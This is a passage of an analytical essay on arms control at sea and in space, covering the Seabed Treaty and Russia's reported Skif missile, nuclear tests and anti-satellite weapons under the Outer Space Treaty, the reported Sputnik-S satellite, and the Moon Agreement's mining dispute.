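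The second weapon, a missile called Skif, is much closer to what the drafters had in mind. On 21 May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia was working on a secret project to hide ballistic missiles several hundred metres underwater and activate them remotely. Euromaidan Press, summarising the investigation, describes Skif as a modified version of the Sineva missile carried by Russian submarines, with a range of up to several thousand kilometres. Western intelligence services have been watching the *Zvezdochka*, a 96-metre ship built to move heavy equipment at sea, in connection with the project.

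It is unclear how far the project has progressed. The broadcasters relied partly on unnamed intelligence sources, and Russia's defence ministry declined to comment. But Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, said in 2017 that Skif missiles were already part of the arsenal. Helge Adrians, a German naval officer quoted in the report, thinks they would be very difficult to destroy and would let Russia keep its deterrent with fewer submarines and crews. Planners saw much the same advantages in the seabed in the 1960s.

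The broadcasters say the missiles would lie in Russian waters, but that alone doesn't settle whether the treaty allows them. A nuclear-armed Skif would be lawful within 12 miles of the Russian coast but a clear violation at 50 miles, even though Russia controls fishing and minerals out to 200 miles. The White Sea, where the *Zvezdochka* has its home port, is the obvious lawful site, because Russia treats it as internal waters and parts of it are more than 300 metres deep. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs warned of something similar, that Moscow might use its own reading of the law of the sea to claim the Sea of Okhotsk for such weapons.

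Damage to cables is the most visible problem on the seabed, and the treaty does not cover it. *Seabed War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes growing Russia-linked threats to telecommunications, energy and underwater surveillance equipment. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland, damaging a power cable and several data cables. Its officers denied acting deliberately, and a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. Even the full demilitarization that Moscow proposed in 1969 would not have covered such an incident, because an anchor is neither a weapon of mass destruction nor a military installation.

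That proposal would now be awkward for Russia. In December 2025, the Bulgarian news site Fakti reported on an investigation into "Harmony", a Russian network of underwater sensors in the Arctic meant to protect the country's nuclear weapons. Russia spent more than ten years buying Western equipment for the network. The Soviet draft of 1969 would make any of those sensors more than 12 miles from shore illegal.

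### Whether the ban matters more now

If Skif is real and stays near the Russian coast, Gray's followers can fairly say they expected a state that wanted a banned weapon to find a version the treaty permits. Staying within the 12-mile zone would also constrain Russia little, since a missile that flies several thousand kilometres can reach most of Europe from the White Sea. Russia would probably prefer home waters anyway, because it can guard and repair the missiles there. Its compliance would therefore not show that the treaty had restrained it.

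The treaty would matter more for weapons that had to be near their targets. Without the treaty, a state could place nuclear mines or short-range missiles on the seabed just outside another country's territorial waters, where they might strike with only a few minutes' warning. Few states could have done this in 1971. If undersea robots make it cheaper, the ban will protect more countries than it did then.

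The treaty's protection is limited by what others can detect. According to the 1968 estimate, the United States had a reasonable chance of noticing preparations for a deployment under the open ocean, a considerably lower chance of finding missiles in enclosed seas, and almost no chance of finding untended nuclear mines. The analysts expected a government that could no longer tolerate the treaty to leave it openly, probably after preparing in secret. The required three months' notice would give its rivals a short warning.

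A ban on an unwanted weapon can therefore become more valuable once a state wants the weapon, but only where the ban already applies. Russia would be unlikely to agree today to keep nuclear missiles off the deep seabed if it had not done so in 1971, and other governments can object to a breach without negotiating a new rule. Gaps in the ban also become harder to close once a state wants the weapon. Russia accepted a ban on missile launchers in its own coastal waters under START I, when it had little use for them there, but to restore that ban now it would have to give up Skif.

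## Earth orbit: a nuclear ban that left other weapons lawful

The United States and the Soviet Union had already tested nuclear weapons in space before governments banned them from orbit in 1967. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) counts about 20 of these tests in the upper atmosphere and space between 1958 and 1962. The results gave both countries their own reasons to want a ban, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty added to their restraint.

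### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States launched a 1.4-megaton warhead from Johnston Island in the Pacific and exploded it 400 kilometres up. The test, called Starfish Prime, was one of a series meant to find out whether a nuclear explosion could disable long-range missiles, an anti-missile system and Soviet radio links. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

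At that height there is almost no air to carry a blast wave, but the radiation travels a long way. X-rays can ruin satellites in direct view of the bomb. Gamma rays reach the upper atmosphere and knock electrons out of the air, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects those electrons, producing the electromagnetic pulse that reached Hawaii. The slowest effect, which did the most harm to satellites, came from electrons given off by the bomb's radioactive debris. The magnetic field traps many of these electrons, and they spread into a belt around the whole planet. Any satellite whose orbit crosses the belt receives another dose of radiation on every pass.

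At least a third of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or went up in the following weeks were damaged, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026). The United States had unintentionally damaged its own satellites and an ally's, including Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the explosion, and Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite.

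Soviet tests over Kazakhstan that autumn used 300-kiloton warheads. One test, on 22 October, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, knocked out telephone lines and underground power cables and set fire to a power plant 600 kilometres from the test site. The Outer Space Institute thinks that these unexpected effects and the crisis together led the two governments to negotiate the 1963 treaty that ended nuclear tests in space.

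By then the United States had decided against keeping bombs in orbit. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that it had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction there, and argued that an American programme would encourage a Soviet one. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to refrain from placing such weapons in orbit, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty made this a binding obligation in 1967.

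An orbiting bomb was also a poor weapon. It would pass over its target only at certain times and nobody could repair it, while a missile in a silo could reach the same target in half an hour. Gray's followers can therefore cite the nuclear ban as another case of states giving up what they did not want. But supporters of early bans would make Gilpatric's argument about encouraging the Soviets. The two explanations are compatible, and American records of the time support both.

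Cotterell knows of no country that has placed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Institute says that states have consistently respected the ban. The treaty gives no right to look inside satellites, so nobody has confirmed this by inspection.

### The Soviet missile that flew part of an orbit

Less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, US defense secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing a missile that came very close to what the treaty banned. The missile would lift a nuclear warhead into low orbit, then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. This is called fractional orbital bombardment.

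An ordinary long-range missile flying from Soviet Central Asia to Washington would pass over the Arctic, climb to more than 1,000 kilometres and arrive in about half an hour. American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain covered that route. The new missile could instead fly over the southern hemisphere at a height of about 150 kilometres. It would fly about three-quarters of an orbit in a little over an hour and approach from the south, where the United States had few warning radars. The Soviet Union accepted a smaller warhead and lower accuracy in exchange for surprise.

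McNamara said that this was no breach, because the warhead would not complete a full orbit and the test flights had presumably not carried a real one. The first argument is weak, because an object moving at orbital speed above the atmosphere is in orbit even if it later brakes, and Article IV does not mention completing a circuit. The second is much stronger. A missile in a silo is not in space and a dummy warhead is not a nuclear weapon, so the Soviet Union would have broken Article IV only by starting a nuclear war.

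Washington probably had other reasons to be lenient. It had considered and rejected a similar missile, and it was developing satellites that could detect a launch by its heat, whatever route the missile took. An accusation might also have wrecked a treaty that was 24 days old.

The Soviet Union kept 18 of these missiles on duty from 1969 to 1983. SALT II and START I both banned them. START I's ban lapsed in 2009, along with its rule against missile launchers on the coastal seabed. American officials said China sent a gliding vehicle around the world on a similar path in 2021. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

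The treaty did not produce this design, even though the same Soviet rocket could have left a warhead in orbit. Soviet engineers began the design in 1962, five years before the treaty, and they had the same practical reasons as the Americans to keep warheads on the ground. The treaty may have discouraged a later version that stayed in orbit.

### Interceptors, missiles and debris

From 1964 to 1975 the United States kept nuclear missiles on Johnston Island to destroy Soviet satellites. Article IV did not cover them because they were based on the ground. Firing one would have damaged American satellites too, as the 1962 Starfish Prime test, launched from the same island, had shown.

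The Soviet Union preferred a conventional weapon, an interceptor that followed its target into orbit, caught up within one or two circuits, and exploded into shrapnel. It launched about twenty of these between 1968 and 1982. In 1974 it also put a cannon on a crewed space station, Salyut 3, and Article IV permitted both weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The Soviet side argued that the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle grab a satellite, was such a weapon. The talks ended without an agreement and did not resume after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

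Missiles launched from the ground or from aircraft then became the usual method. They destroy a satellite by hitting it. How long the fragments stay in orbit depends largely on the height of the collision, because thin air at lower altitudes drags them down.

| Date | State | Height of target | Debris large enough to track | How long it stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | About 550 km | Nearly 300 pieces | Almost twenty years for the last piece |
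| January 2007 | China | About 865 km | More than 3,000 pieces | Decades for many pieces |
| February 2008 | United States | About 250 km | Fewer than 200 pieces | Under two years |
| March 2019 | India | About 280 km | More than 100 pieces | About three years |
| November 2021 | Russia | About 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces | About two years for most pieces |

All four states destroyed their own satellites, and none broke Article IV. Article IX of the treaty requires a state to consult others before an activity it has reason to believe could interfere harmfully with theirs. Neither China in 2007 nor Russia in 2021 consulted other states first. Debris from the Russian satellite forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

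In April 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more destructive tests of this kind. That December the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to ask every state to do the same. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes that China and Russia voted against the request. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, since it had already shown twice that its missiles worked.

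The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing counterspace weapons, including interceptors, lasers, jammers and cyberattacks. It finds that states fighting current wars have used only methods that leave satellites intact. Jamming, for example, stops when the jammer is turned off, produces no debris and is easier to deny than destroying a satellite.

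### The American allegation and the Russian veto

In February 2024 Mike Turner, who chaired the House intelligence committee, warned of a "serious national security threat". News organisations soon reported that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. In May Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said in remarks quoted by the Outer Space Institute that Russia had been pursuing such a weapon for years but had not deployed one. She also said American analysts thought that a large enough explosion in the right place would make low Earth orbit unusable for some time.

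Russia denied it. On 24 April 2024 Japan and the United States asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm Article IV's ban on placing nuclear weapons in space. Their draft also went beyond the treaty by urging states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which Article IV allows them to build. Thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

Russia and China had tried and failed to add a call to keep weapons of every kind out of space. Russia's own draft, put forward in May, also failed, with seven votes on each side and one abstention. Russia could fairly object that the American text covered only weapons of mass destruction, but that does not explain why it vetoed a promise it says it keeps. The clause on development may have been the real obstacle.

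The public evidence was thin and centred on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into a circular orbit 2,000 kilometres up. Russia's defence ministry said it would test equipment under radiation, while American officials linked it to the nuclear project. Bart Hendrickx, who tracks Russian satellites, concluded from its manufacturer and orbit that it was probably a military radar satellite. Every four days it retraced its path over the ground to within about a kilometre, which is ideal for comparing radar images. He found no obvious sign in public sources of a direct link to a nuclear weapon. By April 2025 the satellite was tumbling out of control.

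### American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, told a conference near Washington that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. No American official had acknowledged having such weapons before. Randolph (2026), in *It's official*, calls Meink's statement the first such admission by any global power.

Meink gave no details. The weapons might ram satellites, jam them or attack their software, all of which Article IV permits. A day later General Douglas Schiess, who heads the Space Force, said the weapons could defend against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association infers that the Pentagon might use them against satellites that help an enemy fight on the ground, as well as to protect its own satellites. Schiess's phrase would cover a case CNN reported that week, in which Russia gave Iran intelligence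 from satellites before a missile attack in March wounded 12 American service members in Saudi Arabia.

Meink defended the deployment by asking whether anyone in the room doubted that China and Russia had been developing such weapons. In the earlier calculation about two states that fear being second, each stays unarmed only while it thinks the chance that its rival will arm is below 12.5%. Meink's question implied near certainty, and at that level of suspicion even a government that would prefer an orbit with no weapons does better by arming.

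China responded by opposing an arms race in space, and Russia called for "complete demilitarization", much as the Soviet Union had for the seabed in 1969. Neither accused the United States of breaking Article IV, and the facts it had disclosed showed no breach. On 8 October, Vesti.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе* reported a joint statement in which Russia and Belarus condemned weapons of any kind in space and cited Golden Dome, an American missile defence project that is supposed to include interceptors in orbit.

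The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the two largest nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, from developing, testing or deploying such interceptors or any other missile defence based in space. This obstacle to conventional weapons in orbit lasted thirty years. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, once its government wanted missile defences more than it wanted the treaty, as Gray would have expected.

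### Sputnik-S

On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Russia might soon launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) summarises their account. The satellite has been ready near Moscow for several years. In early November intelligence agencies warned that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and the German armed forces' Space Command thought it might reach orbit as early as December.

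The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "part of a propaganda campaign" and said that Russia used space exclusively for peaceful purposes. According to Cotterell, the embassy also claimed to adhere strictly to the Outer Space Treaty. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said the reports were too speculative to take seriously. No launch had been reported by early December.

If Sputnik-S exists as described, Russia has not yet broken Article IV, because the satellite is on the ground. A launch with a warhead aboard would be the first known breach of the nuclear ban, even if Russia never used the weapon.

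The allegation has some support beyond the German reports. The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed in 2024, and again in October 2026, that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's Space Command, spoke more cautiously of a "suspicion" in June 2026. The claim that a launch is near is newer and depends on unnamed intelligence sources. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) says Sputnik-S is believed to be an operational version of Cosmos 2553. If Hendrickx is right that Cosmos 2553 was a radar satellite, that part of the story is doubtful.

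It is also unclear what Russia would gain. The Outer Space Institute sees no net military advantage. Radiation and debris could make the weapon unreliable, its orbit would limit when Russia could use it, and enemies could attack it. The institute suggests that Russia may have only a technical project, or may have spread the story to alarm NATO. American intelligence, however, thinks that almost nothing could effectively counter such a satellite once it was in orbit. Both judgements could be partly true, since a missile might be able to reach the satellite but arrive too late to stop Russia from detonating it.

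The strongest military argument for the weapon is that it might be effective against thousands of small satellites, although an orbiting bomb was a poor way to attack cities in 1962. About 15,800 working satellites now circle the Earth, many of them in large networks such as SpaceX's Starlink, which Ukraine's army has used against Russia. Destroying such a network would take thousands of ordinary missiles. Experts cited by Meduza say a single nuclear explosion might disable a third of all satellites in low orbit within hours or days. Western armed forces would lose more than Russia's because they depend more on satellites.

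Even an unproved allegation can encourage an arms race. A representative of the German military's cyber and information command told the journalists that protecting German systems against a nuclear explosion in space would be enormously expensive, and instead proposed developing weapons that could disable hostile satellites. Article IV would also allow these weapons if they were conventional.

### Why wider bans stalled

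In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty that would forbid states to place any weapon in space, or to threaten or use force against objects there. They revised it in 2014. The United States and its allies reject it, mainly over verification and ground-based weapons.

The draft contained no means of checking compliance, and the 2014 version left this to a possible later agreement. Checking would be difficult even with such an agreement, because many spacecraft with peaceful uses could also serve as weapons. In 2025, for example, China probably tested refuelling one satellite from another, according to the Secure World Foundation. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite and attach itself for refuelling can also damage one.

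The draft would ban states from firing missiles from the ground at other countries' satellites. It would still allow them to build such missiles and test them on their own satellites, as Russia did in 2021. China and Russia had both invested in these missiles, and the United States had more to lose from them.

Western governments, like Russia and China, have offered to ban mostly what the other side needs. They prefer rules about behaviour, and their main proposal is a ban on destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It would stop Russia and China from improving their missiles but would not restrict weapons in orbit. The United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct such tests, and it did not break that pledge when it revealed its orbital weapons in 2026.

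Votes at the United Nations give a misleading impression of progress, because the resolutions below are not binding and the United States, which has the most satellites, opposed two of them. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* records a 2024 vote of 166 to 8 for a resolution on responsible behaviour in space. In December 2025, 173 states supported a resolution on transparency in space, while Israel, Ukraine and the United States voted against it, according to a United Nations summary. *Outer Space Arms Race* (Hall, 2026) reports that 180 states supported an Egyptian resolution on preventing an arms race in space in October 2026, and that only Israel and the United States opposed it.

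Russia has had less success with a simpler promise, that states will not be the first to put weapons in space. The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on this every year since 2014, including *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025) on 1 December 2025. Western states oppose it, partly because nobody has defined a weapon in space. In one committee vote that TASS reported, 123 states supported the Russian text and 50 opposed it. The promise also expires, in effect, once another state puts a weapon there. A government that has made the promise can now cite Meink's announcement as a reason to follow the United States.

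Russia proposed a broader ban in October 2026, asking UN members to adopt national and international legal commitments not to place any weapon in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). If the reports about Sputnik-S are accurate, Russia was campaigning for a total ban while it kept a nuclear satellite ready to launch. The campaign carried little risk because Russia could expect the United States to refuse.

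Delegates now discuss both approaches in one working group, which the General Assembly created by merging two rival plans. Its chair, Carlos Foradori, told a United Nations committee that the agreement to create it was an important diplomatic achievement. The group can only recommend measures. An earlier group of experts failed to reach the consensus it needed. The working group opened its fourth session on the day the Sputnik-S reports appeared. France immediately raised the reports and also said that a Russian satellite had threatened to collide with a commercial one. Hall describes the debate as deadlocked in every UN forum. The United States, China and Russia recently agreed to hold separate talks on nuclear risk, and Cotterell suggests the three could discuss the problem there.

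### Restraint where the damage is shared

States have been most careful with the weapons that would harm their own satellites. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962. Several states have destroyed their own satellites in tests, but none has destroyed an enemy's in war, although Article IV permits weapons that could. Jamming, which does no lasting damage, is frequent. Article IV alone does not explain this pattern, because it restricts a missile that leaves debris in orbit for decades no more than it restricts a jammer.

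Shared damage also explains why the nuclear ban may now fail. In 1967 both superpowers expected to depend on satellites. Today Russia depends on them less than its rivals do, so a nuclear explosion in orbit would harm it less. If Russia launches Sputnik-S, Gray's followers will be able to argue that the ban lasted only while the weapon had little military value. China would be a useful comparison, because it has many satellites to lose and so has a reason to keep the ban whatever Russia does.

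The record better supports Gray's view that Article IV banned only useless weapons, rather than the worst ones. The United States gave up an orbital weapon it had already said it did not plan to build, and kept its ground-based nuclear anti-satellite missiles. The Soviet Union had flown prototypes for its interceptor in 1963 and 1964, and Article IV did not restrict that weapon. Eisenhower had warned in 1960 that the chance to act before states developed interests in such weapons would last only a few years, and the treaty came too late for conventional weapons.

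The nuclear ban still has some effect. Russia could leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice and launch the satellite openly, but it denies having such plans and says it complies. Russia evidently thinks admitting to a nuclear weapon in orbit would harm its interests. Without Article IV, it could have said, as Meink did, that its rivals were arming too. If a finished satellite has been in storage for years, the ban may be one reason, though Russia could have kept it there as a threat.

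Deudney would see a warning in the fact that restraint depends on the damage harming everyone involved. Radiation trapped around the Earth would be a disaster for countries that need low Earth orbit but only an inconvenience for a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, which would have less reason to hold back.

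## The Moon Agreement: a wider ban that the leading space powers refused

A state that used a transmitter on the Moon to jam a rival's satellites might not break the Outer Space Treaty. The transmitter is not a weapon of mass destruction, and if it normally serves a science station, it may not count as a military installation either. The jamming would probably violate Article 3 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, which bans hostile acts from the Moon whatever equipment is used. But the agreement has only 17 parties (Fukushima, 2026), compared with 118 for the Outer Space Treaty (Barentine and Venkatesan). The governments that stayed out objected mainly to Article 11, which deals with mining.

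### What the ban on hostile acts adds

The Outer Space Treaty's arms control provisions mostly limit what states may place or build, such as warheads and bases. Article 3 of the Moon Agreement adds a rule about conduct. Such a rule suits equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as a transmitter, because nobody has to decide what the equipment is for until someone misuses it. Western governments now prefer rules about conduct for Earth orbit, although most of them never joined the Moon Agreement.

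The Moon Agreement's ban on force and hostile acts may restrict states less than it seems to. When France signed the agreement in 1980, it declared that the ban on force only repeated what the UN Charter already required. The Charter allows self-defence, so on the French reading a state under attack could still fight back from the Moon. The agreement also doesn't define "hostile act", so a government could argue that jamming isn't one.

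A party that suspects a breach can demand consultations, and the accused state must begin them without delay. If the talks fail, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General for help without the other's consent, but nobody can impose a ruling.

### How mining entered the treaty

Argentina proposed in 1970 that the Moon's resources should be the common heritage of mankind. The Soviet Union's own draft, put forward in 1971, left out that principle. The UN's space committee later passed a compromise text that included it. Arthur Dula, a Houston patent lawyer who opposed the text, dates its passage to 3 July 1979.

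Heim (1990), in *Exploring the Last Frontiers for Mineral Resources*, found no agreed definition of common heritage, but most versions had five elements: no national ownership, shared management, shared benefits, exclusively peaceful use, and preservation for future generations. The countries that promoted the idea therefore saw peace and the sharing of wealth as parts of it. Most of these countries had no space programme and would have gained little from a treaty that only kept weapons off the Moon.

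The agreement left the legality of commercial mining unclear. Article 11 forbids anyone to own resources "in place", which suggests that a company might own ice once it had dug it up. Article 6 lets parties use lunar materials to support their missions during scientific work. The drafters left the rules for commercial mining to a later conference, and governments disagreed about whether companies could start before it met.

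### The campaign in Washington

The loudest American opponents were the L5 Society, a group of about 3,500 people who wanted to build colonies in space. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) reports that the society's leaders feared the treaty would scare off investors and limit settlers' freedom. Keith Henson, one of the founders, seems to have disliked the inspections as well as the mining rules. He complained that the treaty authorised "warrantless searches", presumably meaning the visits that Article 15 allows.

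The society hired Leigh Ratiner, a lobbyist who had spent four years as the chief American negotiator on deep-seabed resources. In *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, Ratiner (1979) argued that the draft law of the sea convention showed what common heritage would mean in practice. If the resources belong to everyone, only an organisation of all countries can dispose of them. The seabed organisation was to have an assembly with one vote per country, where developing states would hold a majority. No country able to mine was sure of a seat on the executive council, no court could review most of the decisions, and no company had a right to a site. The draft also limited how much metal could reach the market. Ratiner doubted that anyone would put $1 billion into a mine on those terms.

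The State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, disputed the comparison. According to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), he told a Senate subcommittee that the Moon Agreement did not suspend mining, did not oblige the United States to accept a regime it disliked, and would not import the seabed's definition of common heritage. Owen had a reasonable case on the text, since Article 11 says the common heritage principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". Ratiner answered that investors would not risk money on a legal interpretation that most countries rejected. He proposed that the United States refuse to sign until other governments accepted a protocol defining common heritage, but admitted, when a senator asked, that they probably would not accept one.

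By then the campaign had largely succeeded. In November 1979 the American delegate voted for the text in a UN committee, but senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits, using a draft Ratiner had supplied, wrote to the secretary of state urging the United States not to sign. The State Department suspended its plans to sign and referred the question to a group of officials from several agencies. After Ronald Reagan became president, the White House dropped the matter, and insiders told L5 News (1982) that the treaty was "essentially dead".

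The L5 Society took the credit, but Michaud thinks Congress acted mainly to protect seabed mining. Thomas Heppenheimer, an engineer in the movement, called the society "the tail on a very large dog". The concern over seabed mining would explain why a treaty about lunar mines caused so much trouble when, as Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* noted, neither superpower was likely to send anyone back to the Moon soon.

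The Moon Agreement also counts against Moorhouse's suggestion that states agree more readily about the distant future than about mining that is about to start. Lunar mining was distant in 1979, but American companies expected to mine the seabed within years and saw the agreement as a precedent for seabed rules. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, expressed "massive indifference" to the treaty and preferred to write rules once the activity was feasible. He warned that rules written too early might damage national interests that nobody could yet foresee.

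The Soviet Union did not sign either, although it had originally proposed a Moon treaty. Heim reports that both superpowers opposed a mining regime with one vote per country. The agreement needed only five ratifications, but the fifth did not come until June 1984. The agreement entered into force a month later.

### The same principle on the seabed

The law of the sea convention, which opened for signature in 1982, set up the International Seabed Authority to license mines beyond national waters. It also created a company, the Enterprise, to compete with private mining companies, and required miners to share technology and profits. The United States refused to sign, and several industrial countries made separate agreements to keep their mining claims from overlapping, so by 1990 there were two competing systems for the same minerals.

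Neither had produced a commercial mine, and metal prices were low. As the convention approached the 60 ratifications it needed, developing countries faced the prospect of an authority that lacked the states able to fund it or to mine. In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that kept the words "common heritage of mankind" but removed much of what Ratiner had attacked. It ended compulsory technology transfer and the production limits. It let small groups of leading consumers or investors block decisions in the council, and it reserved a seat there for the largest economy, which would be the United States if it joined.

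Changing the terms won over most of the industrial states. Germany, Japan, France, Russia and Britain joined within three years. The United States, which has the largest economy, signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, outside the Authority's system.

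The Moon Agreement came up for review in the same year, 1994, ten years after it entered into force, but the General Assembly took no action. Industrial states had a strong reason to rescue the law of the sea convention, because it also settled rights of passage for their navies and control over coastal fish and oil. The Moon Agreement offered them no comparable benefit, since most of its peace clauses repeated the Outer Space Treaty, which they had already joined, and no one was close to mining the Moon.

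### Saudi Arabia leaves

Saudi Arabia, which had joined the Moon Agreement in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later. No other party has left. The UN's published record does not include a reason, but six months before giving notice Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space activity that the United States introduced in 2020. The Accords endorse mining in space and do not mention common heritage.

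Signing the Artemis Accords did not force Saudi Arabia to leave the Moon Agreement. Forczyk's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* lists Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, all parties to the Moon Agreement, among the Accords' signatories. A government can accept both agreements if it thinks that companies may extract resources now and that a future regime may regulate them later, but it cannot easily promise investors that the later regime will leave their profits alone.

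The Artemis Accords have spread much faster than the Moon Agreement did. Oman became the 61st signatory on 26 January 2026, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026), and others have followed. Signing the Accords requires less of a state, because they are political commitments that are not legally binding. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) lists "peaceful purposes" first among the ten principles, but the Accords contain no new ban on weapons or hostile acts.

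### Safety zones and rival bases

Two groups of states now plan bases near the Moon's south pole, one led by the United States and the other by China and Russia. China and Russia hope to have their base, the International Lunar Research Station, working by about 2035. The groups overlap a little. *Serbia and Mauritius joined the Artemis Agreements* reports that Serbia already belonged to the Chinese-Russian project when it signed the US-led Artemis Accords.

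Both want the same few places near the pole, where some ridges are in sunlight for most of the year and ice lies in dark craters close by. A base there would have power and water, while most of the Moon has two weeks of night at a time and little accessible ice.

Neighbours on such a ridge could easily damage each other's equipment by accident. Dust and gravel thrown up by a landing rocket can travel for kilometres, because there is no air to slow them, and scour solar panels or instruments. The Accords therefore provide for safety zones around operations, in which others should give notice and coordinate. The state that sets up a zone is supposed to size it according to the actual hazard, respect free access, and end it when the operation ends.

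If a state declares a zone two kilometres in radius (about 12.6 square kilometres) around a base in the middle of a three-kilometre sunlit ridge, the zone covers the whole ridge. A second state may still land there under the Accords, but it will appear to be at fault for any damage, and a permanent base will need its zone permanently. The first state then controls the ridge without claiming it. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the same result under the Outer Space Treaty, since later arrivals must avoid interfering with operations already in progress.

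Reactors make the problem worse because people will want to keep well away from them. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, ordered work on a 100-kilowatt lunar reactor to be ready for launch by 2030, and warned that the first country to install one might declare a "keep-out zone" against the United States. China and Russia had agreed that May to build a reactor for their own station. The Outer Space Treaty permits power reactors because they are not nuclear weapons. The Moon Agreement would also permit them, but its parties are supposed to notify the Secretary-General, as far as feasible, before they place radioactive material on the Moon.

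The agreement also comes close to setting a rule for crowded sites. Under Article 9, a state may use only the area its station needs and must not block others' access to any part of the Moon. If two operations might interfere with each other, the states must consult. These clauses would give the second state to arrive at the ridge a right to be consulted, though they would not settle which state gets it. They do not bind any of the three countries planning reactors.

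### The United Nations tries again

A UN working group has been drafting principles for space mining, and its chair and vice-chair sorted the proposals by how much support they had. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) reserves the Moon and all space mining for exclusively peaceful purposes in the part that states broadly accepted. A second part contains the clauses on which states had no common understanding, including a statement that extraction is not in itself national appropriation, a right to declare temporary safety zones, and possible future rules on sharing benefits.

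The October 2025 draft had not settled the disagreement over extraction, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). In April 2026 the working group told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that it hoped for consensus by 2027. The principles would not be legally binding, and the American delegation said at the same session that space needed no further binding agreements. The wording on sharing is also disputed. The Secure World Foundation reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and that China and others resisted the change.

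### Whether sharing the wealth sank the arms control

The seabed is the nearest thing to a test, because governments dealt with weapons and minerals there in separate treaties. In December 1970 the General Assembly approved the Seabed Treaty and, ten days later, declared the deep seabed's resources the common heritage of mankind. Both superpowers had joined the weapons treaty by the time it entered into force in 1972, but the dispute over mining lasted another twenty-two years. The Moon Agreement covered both subjects, and the dispute over mining kept the leading powers out of the whole agreement. Michaud records objections about investment, mining and settlers' liberties, but none to the ban on force.

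But the comparison makes separating a weapons ban from mining rules look more effective than it may be. The Seabed Treaty was easy to accept because it banned weapons that few states wanted. If France is right that Article 3 only restates the Charter, the world lost little when the space powers didn't join. If the article also forbids states to jam or blind satellites from lunar orbit, the same powers might have refused it even without Article 11, as they have refused to give up conventional weapons around the Earth. The mining clause certainly kept them out of this treaty, but because nobody has offered them Article 3 on its own, it is unclear whether the clause also prevented a stronger ban.

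Those who defend joining the two subjects reply that a weapons ban is fragile while the motive to fight remains. The sailors at Hope Bay fired over a disputed claim, and the freeze on claims probably did more to stop such clashes than the ban on bases. Su (2010), in *The ‘Peaceful Purposes’ Principle in Antarctica*, considers mineral exploitation the most significant threat to peace on that continent. The parties have so far prevented it by banning mining. The Moon has no such ban and no rule for dividing the best sites. The Outer Space Treaty bars a state from owning a ridge but not from occupying one, and a government with a costly base there will want to protect it.

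This is a good argument for some rule about resources, but it does not show that the rule must share out profits. Even opponents of common heritage accept part of the argument. The National Space Society, into which the L5 Society merged in 1987, rejects the principle in *Benefit Sharing of Space Development and Space Resource Exploitation* (2025) but wants resources reserved for latecomers, who would have to invest to use them. It also opposes any new global body with authority over space resources, so it is unclear who would enforce the reservation.

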